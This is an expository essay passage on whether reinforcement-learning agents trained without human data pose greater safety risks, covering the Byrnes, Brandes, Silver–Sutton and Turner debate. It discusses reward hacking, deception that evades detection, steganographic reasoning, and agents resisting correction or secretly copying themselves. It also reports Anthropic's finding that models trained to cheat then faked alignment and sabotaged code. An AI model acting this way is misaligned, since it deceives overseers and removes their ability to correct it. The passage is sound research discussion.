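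The results also don't show that human data were necessary. Claude and GPT-6 Astra both learned from human text, and nobody has trained a comparable system without it. The Riemann proof also builds on Mathlib, a library in which people wrote the definitions and many of the earlier theorems. A system that started from nothing would have to develop its own mathematics or receive Mathlib as part of its environment. If it received Mathlib, people would disagree about whether it had learned without human data.

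A fairer test would train two agents, one starting from human data and one from scratch, on the same tasks with the same total computing power, including any used for pretraining. The agent that started from human data would probably lead at first, as the imitation network did in Go until AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The test would measure whether the other agent ever caught up outside board games, and how much experience it needed.

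## Why the approach is considered a greater safety risk, and the replies

Some researchers expect an agent that learned mainly from reward to be more dangerous than an equally capable one that learned mainly by imitating people. An agent that learned from scratch might never become as capable as one that started from human text, but these researchers worry more about what would happen if it did.

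Brandes argued this in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), after reports that reinforcement learning had become a key part of training OpenAI's newest models. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents safe, answered Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but argues that nobody yet knows how to make such agents care about people.

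### How reward could lead to harm

An agent could not found a successful company by choosing its actions at random. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that only two explanations for such success work in practice. Either the agent searched for actions that lead to a result, as reinforcement learning and planning do, or it copied what skilled people do. A search keeps whatever produces the result. Byrnes does not object to using search to play chess or design chips, but in an office, one way to get a good result is to deceive the person who measures it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly warns that deception can be the optimal strategy when a reward is flawed.

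Penalising deception helps only partly, because a developer can penalise only the lies that someone detects. As Byrnes puts it, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose a lie gains an agent 1 point and detection subtracts 10. If the chance of detection is p, lying earns 1 − 10p points on average, so training favours lying when p is below one in ten.

Imitating human text restrains a model somewhat, because the people in that text usually solve their problems by acceptable means. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes illustrates how much of a language model's ability comes from this text, using invented probabilities that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The last column adds the size of each improvement in bits, calculated as log₂(new probability / old probability).

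| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| After training on human or AI preferences | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 bits |

On these figures, pretraining provides about 95% of the improvement and also instils human habits. An agent that started from scratch would have to get all 164 bits from search and reward, and neither favours methods that people would accept.

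Such an agent could still watch people, but Byrnes argues that watching would not make it share their values. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing is one way to get some, but it would queue only if it wanted ice cream and had no better way to get it. A language model, by contrast, turns what it observes directly into behaviour, because predicting a person's next word and writing that word are the same operation.

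Byrnes does not think this makes language models permanently safe. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: reliably nice, nice until a chance to betray people arises, and everything else. Their shares might be, for example, 60%, 5% and 35%. Training on human preferences can remove the third kind, but it cannot separate the first two because they look the same to a rater, so the ratio of reliably nice to treacherous behaviour stays at 12 to 1. If the treacherous kind then earns reward on difficult tasks twice as often as the nice kind, selecting behaviour in proportion to reward cuts the ratio to 6 to 1. Byrnes expects a shift in this direction, but he offers only a schematic picture, without measurements.

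Brandes worries most that people will lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning. A model trained only to predict text reasons in ordinary language, and its training gives it no incentive to hide anything there. Once training rewards the final answer, the reasoning only has to help the model reach that answer. Brandes suggests that even if developers required the reasoning to read like a normal argument, the model could learn to put extra information into it. An agent with no pretraining would not start with a human language. DreamerV3, for example, acts on a hidden state made of numbers. Silver and Sutton, who favour such non-human reasoning, accept that it may make systems harder to interpret.

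Brandes also argues that imitation puts only weak pressure on a model to exceed human ability, whereas a reward for solving problems has no such limit. AlphaGo Zero's training loss compared its network with its own search and game results, so nothing in the loss changed when it overtook the best human players. DeepMind found this out by playing it against AlphaGo Lee. A general agent would have no equivalent opponent for most tasks. It might also improve quickly, as AlphaZero did when it went from random play to beating Stockfish in four hours. A developer who planned to study a roughly human-level agent before building a stronger one might then miss the chance.

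An agent that chooses its own tasks is also harder to check in advance. Zhao and colleagues present the absence of an outside supervisor to define tasks or goals as an advantage of Absolute Zero. But it means developers cannot read the problems before training starts, as they could with a fixed set. Testing the finished agent may not make up for this. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, scores on a broad set of benchmarks still looked normal after the skill being trained had collapsed.

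Developers can usually deal with a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work for some time. He argues it would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until nobody could stop it, for example because it had secretly copied itself to other computers. This prediction is hard to test, because a safe agent and a patient, deceptive one would both have a record of good behavior. Byrnes says there might be warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but fears that developers would train those away and conclude that they had solved the problem.

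### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience-based learning increases some safety risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own would give people fewer opportunities to intervene. Silver and Sutton propose keeping these agents under control with a reward that adapts to what the user wants.

Under this proposal, a neural network would calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For a user learning Spanish, it might use exam results. The agent would learn to increase this reward, while a second process adjusted the network to increase the satisfaction the user reported. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, and say it would let a small amount of human data guide a large amount of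 independent learning.

Silver and Sutton see safety benefits in agents that keep learning and have adjustable rewards. Such an agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, whereas a fixed system could not adapt to new circumstances. People could also correct a bad reward before it did much damage. Silver and Sutton use the well-known thought experiment in which an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern would change the agent's goal long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and add that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

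Byrnes objects that an agent could exploit any of the proposed rewards. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or increase hours of sleep by drugging the user. The Spanish tutor could bribe the examiner. Choosing a different combination of signals does not help if the agent can fake all of them, as in this example with two signals scored out of 10.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward with equal weights | Reward with 90% of the weight on steps |
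|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Faking both signals | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Faking earns 10 and coaching earns at most 7, whatever the weights. Byrnes describes the set of possible rewards as a "100-dimensional snake pit" and says a sophisticated method of choosing among them doesn't help if every option is bad.

The user's feedback is supposed to catch such cases, and it often would. For example, someone who finds their tracker on a paint shaker will complain. But this depends on the user noticing the problem, reporting it freely and still having the power to change the reward. Byrnes argues that a capable agent could interfere with all three, since it would also get more reward by deceiving or pressuring the user into giving good feedback.

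In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system built to support human well-being would change course once too many paperclips began to upset people. He also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and called for much more research. Sutton asked in a talk why people expect the worst of AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton's essay also reasons about systems that do not exist yet. Neither Silver nor Sutton explains in these remarks how to stop an agent from manipulating the feedback.

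A shorter time horizon might help, because an agent rewarded for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to spend months acquiring money or influence. But it also has little reason to make useful long-term plans, which are among the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Silver and Sutton also want agents to discover effective strategies that people don't understand, such as Move 37, which was welcome because it could affect only a game of Go. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers, working on a method called MONA, treat such strategies as something to prevent.

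Even a reward with no loopholes might not produce the intended goal. An agent that plans with a learned estimate of value normally corrects a wrong estimate after a bad plan fails, but if the plan was to change its own reward function, the correction comes too late. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug, or takes medicine that blocks its effects, because their current values reject the drug even though it would be rewarding. This is sensible in a person, but a developer would face the same kind of resistance when trying to correct an agent with the wrong values.

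### Turner's reply about reward and goals

Alex Turner, who studied reinforcement learning theory for his doctorate, disputes the idea that training with reward produces an agent that wants reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, he argues that reward is a tool for controlling how strongly training changes the network. In methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO, the basic update is

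change in θ = α · A · ∇ log π(a|s).

The last term is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of action a in situation s. The advantage A is how much better the result was than expected, and α is a constant. If A doubles, the parameters move twice as far in the same direction. The formula does not require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it. Turner wrote that there was "not a single case" of reinforcement learning producing an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise reward.

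He also warns against treating OpenAI's racing boat as a small version of a future system that seizes control of its own reward. The boat circled because training had directly reinforced circling. A system never rewarded for tampering would have to work out the idea for itself, a different process that needs separate evidence.

Turner's argument weakens the case for expecting agents to become obsessed with their own reward. It is a much weaker reply to the worry that training will favour harmful behaviour, because if deception leads to better results, training makes deception more likely whether or not the agent cares about reward. Byrnes also accepts that an agent's goals can differ from its reward, but he finds this worrying because the developer then cannot tell from the reward what the agent will try to do.

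Turner limited his essay to pretrained models with light training on human preferences, and excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. A commenter asked about training an agent on results for an extremely long time, in rich environments, until it learned to pursue goals in general. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", although he did not think it would obviously lead to disaster. Silver and Sutton's proposal is much closer to the commenter's example than to the models Turner was defending.

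### Confinement to games and simulations

Game programs show that single-minded pursuit of a reward is not enough to make an agent dangerous. AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning, yet it has never harmed anyone. It can only choose moves, and its input describes only the board. It has no way to learn that it runs on a computer or that people could switch it off, so it cannot plan to deceive them. The same is true of POET's walkers and DeepNash.

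The danger therefore depends on what an agent can observe and affect, as well as on how it learns. Research on small games gives little reason to worry, but there is more reason as environments become more general. An agent with a web browser, for example, can read about its own developers. A commenter on Brandes's essay argued that the concerns apply less to training a model to answer questions than to training it to accomplish things in the world. Brandes agreed, but expected the second kind of training to become common soon.

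Developers could instead train a general agent inside a simulation, where its mistakes would hurt nobody, and study it before giving it access to anything real. This would reduce the risk during training, but some risk would remain after release because a good simulation is meant to teach skills that work outside it. An agent that learned to manipulate simulated customers might be able to manipulate real ones too.

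Testing in simulation is also less reliable for catching rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Over a million tasks after release, the same agent would do it about 100 times. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in testing and after release, but an agent that could recognise a simulation might behave differently.

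### How much protection human text provides

Models can also learn to deceive from human text, which includes fraud, propaganda and a great deal of fiction. Byrnes notes that language models do not always generalise as a person would, and mentions the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Leaving out this text would remove the examples of deception, but an agent could still discover deception. DeepNash had no human games to copy and had to learn to hide which of its Stratego pieces were strong. An agent trained from scratch would also have no examples of honesty. Byrnes thinks a reward could in principle produce something like human compassion, since people's social instincts appear to depend on the brain's own reward system. But he says nobody understands that part of the brain well enough to copy it.

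An intermediate approach, which uses reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained model, may preserve some of the benefits of human examples. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that such a model might pursue goals effectively while keeping those goals human-like. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and hope that they will develop new science. The models need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to choose based on which ideas work, and that after enough centuries the original training text would have little influence. Nobody has run anything like this experiment, and current training is far shorter, so it is unclear how quickly that influence would fade.

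Readable reasoning may also make reinforcement learning safer in some ways. Another commenter on Brandes's essay preferred a weaker model that reasons at length in text to an equally capable system in which a stronger model does more of the work internally, because people can monitor the written reasoning. To prevent hidden messages, developers could paraphrase the reasoning during training, or have a separate model consider safety. A third commenter doubted that the text reveals the real process, calling the text only a projection of hidden computation.

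Brandes objected to comparing systems with equal ability. He thought the priority was to avoid a dangerous level of ability, which reinforcement learning makes easier to reach. The commenter expected economic pressure to lead developers to build such systems anyway, and wanted them to use the method that was easiest to supervise. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers can be persuaded not to build them. Either way, the benefit of readable reasoning depends on pretraining, so it would not apply to an agent that never learned a human language.

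Commercial pressure could improve safety too, because customers have little use for an agent that cheats. A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable systems. Byrnes agreed that developers could train models not to lie and cheat flagrantly, just as they train them to get the right answer. He is concerned about deception that nobody detects, because customers wouldn't complain about it and training wouldn't penalize it.

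### Evidence from trained models

The most direct example from self-play is a single output in which a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further work on safety. The output is weak evidence that self-play creates hostile goals. The model could have picked up the phrasing from human text, and Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the original Llama model would write something similar. They also did not report that the trained model acted on the statement.

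Researchers at Anthropic ran a more systematic test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. Standard safety training restored good behaviour in ordinary conversations, but some of the misconduct persisted when the model worked as an agent.

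One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct disappeared. This suggests the model had associated forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour, which it could have learned to do from human text. An agent trained from scratch might not make this association, so its cheating might not lead to wider misconduct. But it would also lack the understanding of permission that made the remedy work.

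Both of these systems began as pretrained language models. The evidence shows that training on human text does not prevent serious misconduct, but it cannot show whether agents trained from scratch would behave better or worse. Those agents have mostly worked in games and simulators, where they had no opportunity for comparable misconduct. A direct test would compare an agent trained from scratch with a pretrained one that had similar abilities and the same access to tools.
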